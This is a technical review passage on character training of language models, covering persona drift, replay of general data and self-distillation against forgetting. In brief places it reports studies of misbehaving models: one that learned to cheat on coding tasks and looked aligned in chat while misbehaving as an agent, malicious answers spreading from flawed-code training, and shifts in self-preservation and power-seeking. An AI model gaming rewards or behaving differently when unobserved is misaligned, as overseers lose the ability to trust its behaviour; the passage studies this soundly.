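A character can also fade because of what is already in the conversation. Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a prompt in its usual neutral voice. The fine-tuned model then answered the follow-up "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 on this second answer, averaged over the 11 characters.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
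|---|---|---|---|
| DPO distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The models slipped back into the neutral voice much less often after the introspection stage, which trains each model on text it wrote itself, than after distillation alone. It isn't clear which part of that stage helped. It added about eight million tokens of training to the six million used for distillation, and it included ten-turn conversations, while each distillation example was a single question and answer. More training, or practice with several turns, might have produced some of the same gain. Maiya and colleagues say that separating these causes would require varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective data.

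The researchers did not test conversations beyond the second turn. Their result gives some reason to expect drift in longer ones, because each reply becomes context for the next. If one neutral answer makes another more likely, a single lapse could become lasting. The opposite problem may also occur, since the text was more likely to become too esoteric to understand when the researchers let the models talk to themselves for more than ten turns. A proper test would use a fixed script of user messages, score persona strength and coherence at every turn, and compare the protected model with the unprotected one.

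### Tasks that do not look like chat

In 2026, other researchers tested the same released models on agent-like tasks. They used ten of the 11 characters, omitting the misaligned one because access to its weights is restricted. Each model received a long system prompt listing software tools, followed by a user's task. It then made tool calls and received simulated results until it sent an email. The researchers ran the body of that email through the same type of classifier that Maiya and colleagues used.

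On ordinary chat, F1 was 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. On the emails, it fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Most characters stayed well above chance, but scores varied widely between characters. Training still had some effect, since the original models scored near chance and those with only the distillation stage scored 0.18 to 0.26.

The drop may overstate how much character the models lost. The classifier was trained on chat answers, so it could have missed a character expressed differently in emails. The models may also write plainer emails in any setting. Asking the same models for the same emails in ordinary chat would separate the effect of the email format from that of the tools and the long system prompt.

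Whether a plain email counts as a failure depends on the character. A developer might be glad that a sarcastic assistant writes politely to a client. But a character defined by its values should affect what the model does in a task, and a classifier applied only to the prose can't measure that effect.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested decisions directly. They trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to prefer modest, reliable gains to long shots, while still accepting clearly good bets. The training prompts were open-ended situations, and the main test was a menu of gambles with stated probabilities. Other tests changed the format by making the decision part of a larger piece of work, requiring the model to act through a tool call, replacing the probabilities with words such as "likely", or removing the menu.

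Averaged over these formats, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the menus. On Gemma, the menu-trained models did as well or better. The Qwen figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of twelve constitutions, but they still show that a trained disposition can survive a change of format. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question in a test of gambles close to the point where the intended character should be indifferent. Counting only safe choices would have made this look like a success.

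Chat tests can also mislead about values in the other direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model became misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Further safety training on chat prompts made its chat answers look aligned, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

### Spread across topics

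A character should also hold on topics that its training data didn't cover. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this for two undesirable personas, one that gives unsafe advice and one that flatters the user. They fine-tuned five models on a single topic, such as medicine, and measured how often the persona appeared there and on other topics, such as do-it-yourself repairs. The two rates followed a probit-linear relation:

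$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate on the training topic and $p_{\text{other}}$ the rate on another topic. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly the persona spreads to the other topic as it grows stronger on the training topic. Suppose $\alpha$ is −1 and training raises the rate on medical questions from 50% to 90%. The rate on repair questions then rises from 16% to 42% if the slope is 0.63, but only to 30% if the slope is 0.37.

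When the researchers updated all layers, for each of the 14 main pairs of topics, one line fitted the different models and training settings well, with $R^2$ of at least 0.9. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder. The median $R^2$ was still 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

Learning rate, training time and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved models along the same line. Using LoRA instead of training every weight changed the slope for unsafe advice by at most 0.13 in the model examined most closely. If other characters behave similarly, gentler training that preserves benchmark scores by weakening the character will also weaken it on other topics by a fairly predictable amount.

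The choice of layers changed the slope. For unsafe advice, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 from medicine to repairs, and training only the last three gave 0.37. Training the last layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of topics for this persona. A developer who froze the early layers to protect general abilities might therefore get a character that looks strong on familiar topics but is weaker on others. Flattery, however, spread to new topics almost completely, whichever layers the researchers trained. It is still unclear where a humorous or warm character would fall between these cases, and whether replay or weight merging changes the slope.

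### Spread across system prompts and reasoning settings

Companies often deploy one model under many system prompts, and a trait learned under one may or may not appear under the others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which training rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona prompt. The habit spread, and the chatbot began mentioning goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

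Zhao and colleagues tested how well a trained behaviour stays confined to its system prompt by training 120 models, one for each combination of two original models, four behaviours (such as mentioning goblins) and 15 system prompts. They defined narrowness as the rate of a behaviour under its training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. Behaviours learned under prompts further from the default tended to stay narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. They propose that all of a model's personas share a default persona, and that changes to it spread to the others.

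This seems to favour recipes that train a character without a system prompt, as Maiya and colleagues mostly did. But some protective methods could undo the advantage. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 60% of answers under that prompt and 51% under others. They then repeated the training with replay, mixing in the original model's answers to prompts with no system message. The rate rose to 65% under the training prompt and fell to 5% under others. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour without a system message had almost the same effect.

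This was a success for Zhao and colleagues, who wanted to confine the behaviour. It would be a serious failure for a developer who wants a character to appear everywhere, and testing only under the training prompt would miss it. The researchers varied only fixed system prompts and leave open whether their explanation covers contexts that build up over several turns.

Testing a model with reasoning turned on can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful answers. With reasoning on, models trained on up to 75% harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice, and a clear shift appeared at 90%. With reasoning off, the same models shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

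Kaplan was looking for unwanted changes, but the result also matters for training a character. If reasoning makes answers more like the original model's, the character could be strong in quick replies and weak after long reasoning. Kaplan's experiments don't test this, so a developer would have to measure how strongly the character shows with reasoning on and off.

### Changes in other values

A character can hold firmly and still bring unwanted traits with it, as warmth training did when it made models more willing to agree with false beliefs. *Side Effects of Character Training* reports a broader search, which used EigenBench to score eleven character-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B against all eleven constitutions, based on their answers to moral dilemmas. On its own constitution, the average model gained 156 points over the original. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means its share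 of the judges' approval grew about two and a half times. The sycophancy model gained the most, 241 points, and the "goodness" model gained the least, 15 points. "Goodness" appears to be the character that Maiya and colleagues call flourishing.

Every character except goodness, even the loving one, lowered the goodness score. According to the draft, the original Qwen may have been close to its best on this measure already, so almost any change would make it worse. If so, pulling the weights back towards the original might restore some goodness while weakening the intended character.

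The model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. The draft presents this as a harmful side effect, but the judges may partly have mistaken mockery for malice. In one example, the sarcastic model was asked whether an AI should hide its growing control of a city's traffic signals. It ridiculed the idea and called the AI "an autonomous traffic dictator", which is an objection to the plan if read as irony. When the researchers produced sarcasm with a prompt instead of training, the link with misalignment disappeared, and judges took the answers as a performance.

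The draft is also unclear about which models were tested. According to the main text, they used the adapters released by Maiya and colleagues, which have rank 64 and include the introspection stage. According to the appendix, the adapters had rank 16 and the matrix used checkpoints from the end of DPO. The side effects may therefore come from models that had not gone through the introspection stage.

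Dhoot and colleagues found a more consistent side effect, in which risk-averse training increased all four models' preference for smaller, immediate rewards. Power-seeking changed modestly, and self-preservation rose in some models and fell in others. These results come from multiple-choice questions about attitudes, so they share some of the weaknesses of questionnaires. Each model's average score on a corrected version of MMLU stayed within 1.5 points of its score before the training, so a developer who tested only knowledge and risk-taking would have missed these side effects.

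### What a test battery must contain

To show that a method preserves a character, a developer needs to measure $P$, the share of the character that survives, separately in each setting. These settings should include unfamiliar topics, different system prompts, a neutral first turn, long conversations and tasks with tools. Reasoning models also need testing with reasoning on and off. A method could keep 90% of the character in chat but 30% in agent tasks, and a single average would hide that difference.

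The trait score must respond to partial losses of the character, which a classifier's F1 may not do. Kaplan tested his measure of harmful drift on models made with known "doses" of harmful training data and confirmed that it could detect the differences. A developer could test the trait score the same way by diluting the character data to 75%, 50% and 25% while keeping the amount of training the same. If the score doesn't distinguish the resulting models, it can't be used to show that a protective method kept the character at full strength.

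Kaplan also compares two sets of answers from the same model, which should differ only by noise. In his experiments, most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. The added questions must be independent, so when he wrote six paraphrases of each question, as he did in two of his three sets of tests, he treated each group of six as one unit in the statistics.

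A finding of "no change" should also state how large a change the test could have missed. Suppose two models each show a trait in about half of their answers to 500 independent prompts, and the two models' answers are unrelated. The 95% margin of error on the difference is then about six percentage points. If unprotected training had raised the trait rate by 60 points, a loss of a tenth of that increase could go unnoticed. The developer should decide before testing how large a loss is acceptable, then use enough prompts to rule out a larger one.

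Other values need their own scores. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, although the overall score across seven dimensions hadn't moved. A warm character should be scored at least on honesty, sycophancy and willingness to refuse harmful requests. People should check a sample of the automated judge's verdicts, and the judge should not be the model that wrote the training answers. The ability benchmarks must use the same checkpoints and settings as these tests, or a developer could report character results from one version of the model and the mathematics score from another.

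## Replaying general-purpose data

With replay, the model trains on character data and general-purpose examples at once, minimizing

$$L=(1-r)\,L_{\text{char}}+r\,L_{\text{gen}},$$

where $r$ is the weight that the general examples carry.

One training step of size $\eta$ then changes the general loss by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{gen}}\approx-\eta\big[(1-r)\,\nabla L_{\text{gen}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{char}}+r\,\|\nabla L_{\text{gen}}\|^2\big].$$

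The squared length in the second term is never negative, so replay always pushes the general loss down. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is −0.2. Without replay, each step raises the general loss by $0.2\eta$. With $r = 0.1$, it rises by only $0.08\eta$, and with $r$ above one-sixth, it falls.

The strength of this push depends on how far the model has drifted. On text that the original model wrote, the average gradient is zero before training starts, because the model already assigns the right probabilities to its own output. Replaying this text therefore hardly slows the character training at first. As the model drifts, the gradient from the replayed text grows, and the drift stops where it cancels the gradient from the character data, with each gradient weighted by its share in the training.

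### How much replay is enough

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much replay it takes to prevent forgetting. Their original models were purely pretrained, with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights. They fine-tuned these models on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal documents and computer code, and mixed in between 0 and 5% pretraining text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text. Across 1,500 runs, one formula predicted that loss to within about half a percent on average:

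$$L_{\text{gen}}=L_{\text{gen}}^{0}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Br)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}+E$$

Here $L_{\text{gen}}^{0}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of tokens of new text and $N$ is the number of weights. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Training on more new text causes more forgetting, and larger models forget less. Replay has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by $1+Br$.

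Since $B$ ranges from the hundreds to the thousands, even a very small $r$ makes a large difference. For computer code, $B$ is 1,512 and $\alpha$ is 0.61, so 1% replay divides the middle term by about 5.5. It divides the term by about 28 for mathematics problems, which differ a lot from the pretraining text, and by about 2 for Wikipedia. Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent most forgetting and barely hinders learning the new text.

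Applying the 1% rule to character training would be risky. None of these models had learned to follow instructions, and a small rise in average loss on web text could hide a large fall in performance on long mathematics problems. The researchers also had the real pretraining data, which most developers don't. Their training runs were long, so 1% was a lot of text, about 600,000 tokens in one example. Maiya and colleagues' recipe used about 14 million tokens in total, so 1% would be 140,000 tokens, or 70 reasoning traces of 2,000 tokens each. That seems too few to cover mathematics, code and tool use.

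Other experiments have favoured much larger shares. *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization* (2026) reports a test of ratios of new to replayed examples from 1:4 to 4:1. On the mathematics task, GSM8K accuracy peaked when replay made up a third of the examples and was lower at a fifth. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a Spanish cybersecurity model with only 42 million weights, which needed 25% replay to reach the top score on a conversational test. Both results come from small sweeps on particular tasks. Together with the 1% rule, they suggest that no single ratio works everywhere.

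Replay can also help a model learn the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million weights on mathematics, code and instruction following, and some replay worked better than none for all three. In the best case, replay helped as much as having 1.87 times as much new data. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to navigate websites, and mixing in public instruction data improved its accuracy by up to 4.5%. Replay helped most when pretraining had included little data similar to the new data. Characters may therefore gain less, since pretraining text already includes many sarcastic and loving people, but this is a guess.

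Kotha and Liang note that a replay share of $r$ requires $1/(1-r)$ times as many training steps to keep the amount of new data fixed. At 50% replay, training takes twice as long. If a developer instead kept the total number of steps fixed, the model would see half as much character data, and the character could weaken for that reason alone. A fair test of replay would keep the amount of character data constant.

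### Shares of examples and shares of tokens

Developers often state the replay share as a fraction of examples, but training software often averages the loss over tokens. The two can differ greatly. Suppose 10% of the examples are reasoning traces of 2,000 tokens and the rest are character replies of 200 tokens. Every 100 examples then contain 20,000 tokens of replay and 18,000 tokens of character, so replay supplies about 53% of the training tokens. In general, if replay makes up a fraction $q$ of the examples, its share of the tokens is

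$$r=\frac{q\,\ell_{\text{gen}}}{q\,\ell_{\text{gen}}+(1-q)\,\ell_{\text{char}}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{gen}}$ and $\ell_{\text{char}}$ are the average lengths of the answers. To hold replay to 10% of the tokens in this example, only about 11 examples in 1,000 could be reasoning traces.

Some software averages the loss within each example first. In that case $r$ stays at 0.1, but each token of a character reply counts ten times as much as each token of a trace. A developer who copies a published ratio without checking the averaging could get a very different mixture.

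Replay data can also make up a smaller share of a training set's tokens than of its examples. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion weights, for Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. Three sets of replay data, either written by the original model or taken from its original training data, made up 22% of the examples but less than 10% of the tokens, because the terminal sessions averaged almost 20,000 tokens each. Another 2,000 examples taught the model its new name and maker. These made up 1.7% of the examples but only about 0.03% of the tokens.

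The token shares used in training may have differed from these, because Drayson set the maximum sequence length to 2,048 tokens. If the software truncated every longer example to that length, replay's share would have been roughly 30%. The fine-tuned model scored 94.0% on GSM8K, compared with 93.6% for the original, and both scored 90.2% on IFEval with reasoning on. These are good results, but the report's main comparison has no version trained without replay, so we can't tell from it how much replay contributed. The benchmarks also don't measure how well the model adopted its new identity.

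### Where the general examples come from

Developers can replay pretraining text, public instruction data, reasoning traces, or the original model's own answers. These sources preserve different abilities, and some can harm the model.

**Pretraining text** covers the widest range of knowledge, but few companies release theirs, and replaying text from another model's pretraining set can increase forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026) tested this while fine-tuning the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They measured accuracy on three tests of knowledge and common sense. Training the model to predict the replayed text made it forget more than it did with no replay. The researchers suggest this happened because the model had to learn the new text as well as the new task.

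The same borrowed text almost eliminated the forgetting when it was used for a KL penalty instead of as text for the model to learn to predict. The penalty kept the model's predictions on that text close to the original model's. It worked equally well on text that the model had generated itself, starting from only the marker that begins a document. Given only that marker, even an instruction-tuned model produced articles, stories and computer code instead of chat.

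Marek and colleagues used tiny models in most of their other experiments, where they found a limit to replay. A small model trained on a vast amount of text had so little spare capacity that it couldn't learn Spanish without losing some English, even with a strong penalty. A character probably takes up much less capacity than a language, so this limit may matter little when fine-tuning a model into a character.

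**Public instruction data** is easy to get and includes the question-and-answer format that chatbots need. But other models wrote much of it, and the earlier experiments on copied answers showed that training on another model's chat responses can damage mathematical reasoning.

**Reasoning traces** are the obvious choice for preserving a model's ability to write long solutions. If the model can switch its private reasoning on and off, the replay data should probably include both modes. Drayson collected traces from the original model with reasoning on and plain answers with it off.

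**Answers from the original model** avoid the problem of a foreign style, and they cost only the computing time to generate them.

### Dialogues that the model writes to itself

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested self-written replay most thoroughly in *Talking to Yourself*, with a method they call SA-SFT. Before fine-tuning, the original model writes user messages and answers them. The researchers gave the newer models only the marker that opens a user's turn, and each model continued with a plausible question. They gave Llama 2 a short prompt asking for questions about everyday life. They then mixed 10,000 of these question-and-answer pairs with 10,000 examples of the new tasks and ran ordinary SFT.

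The new tasks were question answering, question writing, sentiment analysis, summarization and translation. The researchers trained five instruction-tuned models, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights, and tested every version on five general benchmarks, which gave 50 comparisons. They also tried mixing in Alpaca or UltraChat, two public instruction datasets, and freezing the bottom six layers. The table gives scores in percent for three of the models when all the weights were updated.

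| Model | Test | Original | New tasks only | Frozen layers | With Alpaca | With UltraChat | SA-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 82.0 | 74.6 | 57.7 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 82.5 |
| | IFEval | 74.1 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 59.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 64.7 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 62.2 | 65.5 |
| | IFEval | 67.6 | 46.1 | 43.8 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 63.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 10.9 | 17.8 | 15.8 | 21.9 | 21.3 |
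| | IFEval | 44.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 22.9 | 26.8 | 25.1 |

By the researchers' count, SA-SFT scored best in 40 of the 50 comparisons. External data also helped in most cases, but which dataset worked better depended on the test. Freezing layers was unreliable, and Qwen scored 17 points lower on GSM8K with frozen layers than after training on the new tasks alone.

SA-SFT is clearly better than no protection, but it doesn't always prevent forgetting. The paper's claim that it keeps performance comparable to the original model's is too generous. In 30 of the 50 comparisons the fine-tuned model scored below the original, and in 11 it was more than two points below. Llama 2 7B lost almost 20 points on IFEval.

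The benefit of replay depended heavily on which model generated the dialogues. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA on the new tasks alone, it scored 65.6% on GSM8K. Adding dialogues it had generated itself raised the score to 74.2%, and dialogues from the much larger Llama 3 70B raised it to 72.8%. Dialogues from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B gave worse results than no replay, with scores of 62.4% and 50.3%.

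The dialogues preserved the models' mathematical ability even without examples of mathematics. Only about 5% of Llama's dialogues and 11% of Qwen's involved mathematics, logic or code. After the researchers removed all of these, Llama still scored 73.7% on GSM8K and Qwen 82.3%, almost the same as with the full set. Replaying GSM8K's training problems worked less well, and accuracy fell sharply before slowly recovering. The researchers conclude that much of the forgetting comes from learning an unfamiliar style. This agrees with the earlier finding that damaged models recovered after training on a few of their own chat answers.

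These results are encouraging for character training, but the researchers didn't train or measure a character, so applying the results there is an inference. They also capped each self-written message at 256 tokens, and their hardest test of written mathematics was GSM8K. It is therefore unclear whether short dialogues also protect the long solutions that suffered most in other experiments.

Too much replay also weakened the new skill. The researchers varied the amount of self-written data from 0.25 to 1.75 times the task data. GSM8K scores generally rose with more replay, but scores on the new tasks dropped sharply above 1.25 times, when replay made up about 56% of the examples. The same happened with UltraChat. The drop could come earlier when training a character, because self-written answers are in the voice the developer wants to change.

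### What default-voice answers do to a character

A character-trained model should stay in character when asked about a barking dog. If the replay data contains similar questions with neutral answers, the model trains on conflicting targets. If the replay questions differ recognizably from those in the character data, the model can fit both by learning to use the character for one kind of prompt and the neutral voice for the other. Either outcome would weaken the character in ordinary use.

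The closest experiments concern harmful traits. In earlier work, models fine-tuned only on code with hidden security flaws gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of such code and ordinary helpful chat, with chat answers from GPT-4.1. Even when chat made up only 10% of the examples, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

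But the models still showed the trait when a system prompt told them to format their answers as Python code, at rates of 25% and 43% for the same mixture. Training on the chat had confined the trait to prompts that resembled the flawed code. A developer who mixed 10% neutral chat into character data might similarly get a model with a strong character on prompts like the character data and none elsewhere. Replay confined a harmless habit in the same way in Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiment.

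Other results show much less dilution. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers trained models on harmful financial, medical or sports advice, with and without chat from UltraChat. Adding the chat slightly reduced the harmful behaviour in some cases but didn't eliminate it, and the topic of the advice mattered far more than whether chat was mixed in. The difference may be because bad advice looks much more like ordinary chat than flawed code does, so the model can't separate it from the chat as easily. No one has tested this explanation directly.

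The topic of the replay data also seems to matter. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 1,000 examples of harmless advice, such as keeping research data so that others can check it. The models then gave similar advice where it was inappropriate, such as about a mobile app's private user data. The rate of bad answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%. Mixing in as many as 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably lower this rate, but mixing in good answers to privacy questions did.

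If characters behave like the other traits tested in experiments, replay will weaken them most on prompts that resemble the replay prompts. Neutral answers to mathematics problems might make a humorous model solve equations plainly while still joking about dogs, which many developers would be happy with. Neutral answers to everyday requests would be a greater threat to the character. A developer could check this inference by measuring $P$, the share of the character that survives, separately on prompts like the replay data and on prompts unlike it.

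A KL penalty on general prompts has the same weakness, since it also preserves the neutral voice. Applying the penalty to documents, as Marek and colleagues did, might avoid this, since articles and code don't contain an assistant's replies. But documents may do less to protect skills learned after pretraining, such as instruction following. Nobody seems to have tried this when training a character.

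### Mixing ratios in role-play training

Researchers who train models for role-play have mixed in general data for years, sometimes in very large shares. *BEYOND DIALOGUE* (2024) started with nine parts ordinary chat to one part role-play, following earlier work. Its final mixture was one part role-play, four parts chat and five parts exercises in matching dialogue to a role's profile. *RoleMRC* (2025) also adds general instructions to its role-play data to prevent forgetting.

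These mixtures don't show that a model trained on so much ordinary chat would keep a default character. In role-play training, the prompt describes the role, so the model can learn to play a role when the prompt includes a description and to answer neutrally otherwise. A default character is supposed to appear without a description, so the model doesn't have that cue.

*PsyMem* (Cheng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful role-play study here because it compares different forms and amounts of general data. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to play characters from novels, each with a profile of 26 numerical ratings of traits, values and behaviour. In the first stage, the models learned to act on these profiles. In the second, they also received relevant memories from the novel, and the researchers mixed in general conversations from the Pure-Dove dataset. They weighted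 the role-play loss 20 times as heavily as the general loss, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.05.

They prepared the general conversations in two ways. One version used the data as it was. For the other, a language model inferred a profile for each speaker and another supplied a scene, so that an ordinary answer became something a described character might say. The answers themselves seem to have stayed the same. GPT-4o then judged how well the trained models matched their roles and how coherent their dialogue was, with these results:

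| Model | Version | Character fidelity | Human-likeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 79.1 | 64.2 | 99.0 |
| | Plain general data | 80.5 | 70.8 | 82.2 |
| | General data with roles | 81.1 | 85.2 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 79.1 | 64.4 | 97.4 |
| | Plain general data | 81.6 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| | General data with roles | 82.6 | 87.6 | 96.2 |

With plain general data, both models gained only about 70% as much character fidelity as they did with roles added. This supports the idea that default-voice data weakens a character, though the differences are a point or less and the researchers report no error bars. Llama's coherence also fell by almost 17 points with the plain data, so the data didn't protect the model well either.

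The researchers also varied the amount of general data for Qwen. Plain data reduced character fidelity. With role data, fidelity was highest at 1,500 samples and lower at 3,000, though still higher than with plain data. They suspect that too much GPT-written text had outweighed the characters from the novels. Adding roles therefore didn't completely prevent replay from reducing fidelity.

In a separate ablation, removing the memory training lowered Llama's score for using memories correctly from 90.2 to 44.2, but raised its scores for social style and decision-making by one or two points. Even data about the characters could therefore slightly weaken some of their traits. The ablations didn't vary the loss weight, and none of the tests covered mathematics, knowledge or tool use. PsyMem gives some evidence on how much replay weakens a character, but almost none on whether it protects general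 abilities.

### Rewriting the replay answers in character

PsyMem's way of adding roles depends on a profile in the prompt, so it won't work for a default character. The equivalent for a default character is to rewrite the replay answers in the character's voice. A humorous model would then train on humorous solutions to algebra problems, and the replay data would reinforce the character instead of contradicting it.

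Rewriting the solutions can change their reasoning. If another model rewrites them, the student may pick up that model's way of working and lose accuracy. A breezy character may also skip steps. The rewritten data could then damage the ability it was meant to protect, even if every final answer is correct.

As a compromise, the developer could keep each worked solution word for word and rewrite only the sentences before and after it. For a reasoning model, the developer could leave the private reasoning untouched and rewrite only the final reply. The model would probably learn to show less character during calculations, which may be acceptable. No experiment has compared this approach with plain replay at equal persona strength.

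## Rewriting training answers in the model's own words

Another option is offline self-distillation, in which the original model rewrites every training answer before fine-tuning begins. The content can then come from elsewhere while the wording is the model's own. Answers written by a different model can teach that model's way of working along with the character, which may make the fine-tuned model worse at mathematics.

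### The rewriting recipe

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, introduced a version called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). A newer method with the same name samples its answers during training instead. Yang and colleagues' version has three steps:

1. The original model receives a prompt and a reference answer, with the instruction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response."
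2. A filter checks the rewritten answer. For mathematics problems it compares the final numbers, and if they differ, the reference answer goes into the training set unchanged.
3. The model trains by SFT on the prompt and the new answer, without the reference.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA on function calls, GSM8K problems or programming tasks. They trained it once on the reference answers and once on its own rewrites of them. The table gives scores in percent, including those on HumanEval, a test of Python programming.

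| Trained on | Answers | Function calls | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| Function calls | Reference | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| | Rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | Reference | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| | Rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| Programming | Reference | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| | Rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

Training on function calls lowered the model's GSM8K score by eight points when it used the reference answers, and by almost nothing when it used the model's own rewrites. Rewriting helped much less with the programming data, which still cut the function-call score by more than half. Some of the gains are tiny. The function-call scores are consistent with a test of 112 questions, on which the difference between 36.6% and 34.8% would be two answers.

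Rewriting also did less for a stronger model. Training Llama 3 8B on function calls lowered its GSM8K score from 81.6% to 77.8% with reference answers and to 79.5% with rewrites, so rewriting prevented less than half of the loss. Rewriting prevented only part of the loss in safety, too. The original Llama 2 gave safe responses to 89% of harmful requests that carried a jailbreak (text designed to defeat its safeguards). This fell to 55% after training on GSM8K's reference answers and to 66% after training on rewrites.

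The best evidence that rewriting itself causes the benefit comes from an experiment in which Yang and colleagues varied the share of rewritten answers in the training set from none to all. As the share rose, scores improved on mathematics, safety and general helpfulness, and the weights changed less from their starting values.

### Why likely tokens need smaller changes

Before it produces a token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the target token $y$ has logit $z_y$ and probability $p_y$, the SFT loss on it is $-\log p_y$, and

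$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y}=-(1-p_y).$$

Training therefore raises the target's logit with a gradient of magnitude $1-p_y$. The magnitude is 0.9 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.1, 0.5 for a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 for 0.99. Text that the model would probably have written anyway produces small gradients, which usually change the weights less.

A rewritten answer isn't quite what the model would have written anyway, because the model had extra information in its prompt while writing. Let $q$ be its distribution over the next token with that information and $p$ its distribution without it. Averaged over tokens sampled from $q$, the gradient on the logit of any token $j$ is

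$$p_j-q_j.$$

Training has no effect on average wherever the extra information doesn't change the model's predictions. Suppose the extra information is a description of a nonchalant character, and it raises the probability of starting an answer with "Oh" from 10% to 90%. Training will then strongly favor that token. But if the model would write the same next digit of a sum with or without the description, training won't change the digit's probability on average. Training on another model's answer isn't selective in this way, because the answer can differ from $p$ in its headings, connecting words and order of steps as well as in its character.

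### Testing the perplexity explanation

If surprising tokens cause the damage, removing them should prevent it. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested this by training models on short Python problems or competition mathematics with four kinds of data:

- the reference answers
- the model's rephrasing of them, following Yang and colleagues
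- correct answers that the model had found for itself, from up to 32 attempts at each problem
- the reference answers with the surprising tokens masked, so that training ignored every token to which the original model gave a probability below 0.4

For Llama 3 8B, average perplexity on the Python tasks was 4.83 for the reference answers, 1.69 for the rephrased versions and 1.16 for the model's own solutions. The table shows the average change in score, as a percentage of the original, on four tests other than the one the model was trained for.

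| Model | Trained on | Reference | Rephrased | Own solutions | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Python | −34.7 | −5.3 | +3.1 | −0.2 |
| | Mathematics | −14.1 | −1.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Python | −38.2 | −3.2 | −8.1 | +0.4 |
| | Mathematics | −36.7 | −14.1 | −1.7 | −2.9 |

Models forgot much less with all three alternatives than with training on the reference answers. But in three of the four cases, rephrasing left the model worse than the original at the task it was trained on. Llama's Python score fell by 9.6%, compared with 2.2% after training on the reference answers. Training on the model's own correct solutions improved performance on the trained task every time.

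Other results in the same paper make perplexity look less important. When Wu and colleagues masked a random quarter of the Python tokens for Gemma, the performance loss on other tests shrank from 38.2% to 8.6%, and masking the least surprising quarter shrank it to 7.9%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from masking any tokens at all, and choosing the surprising ones removed only the remaining loss.

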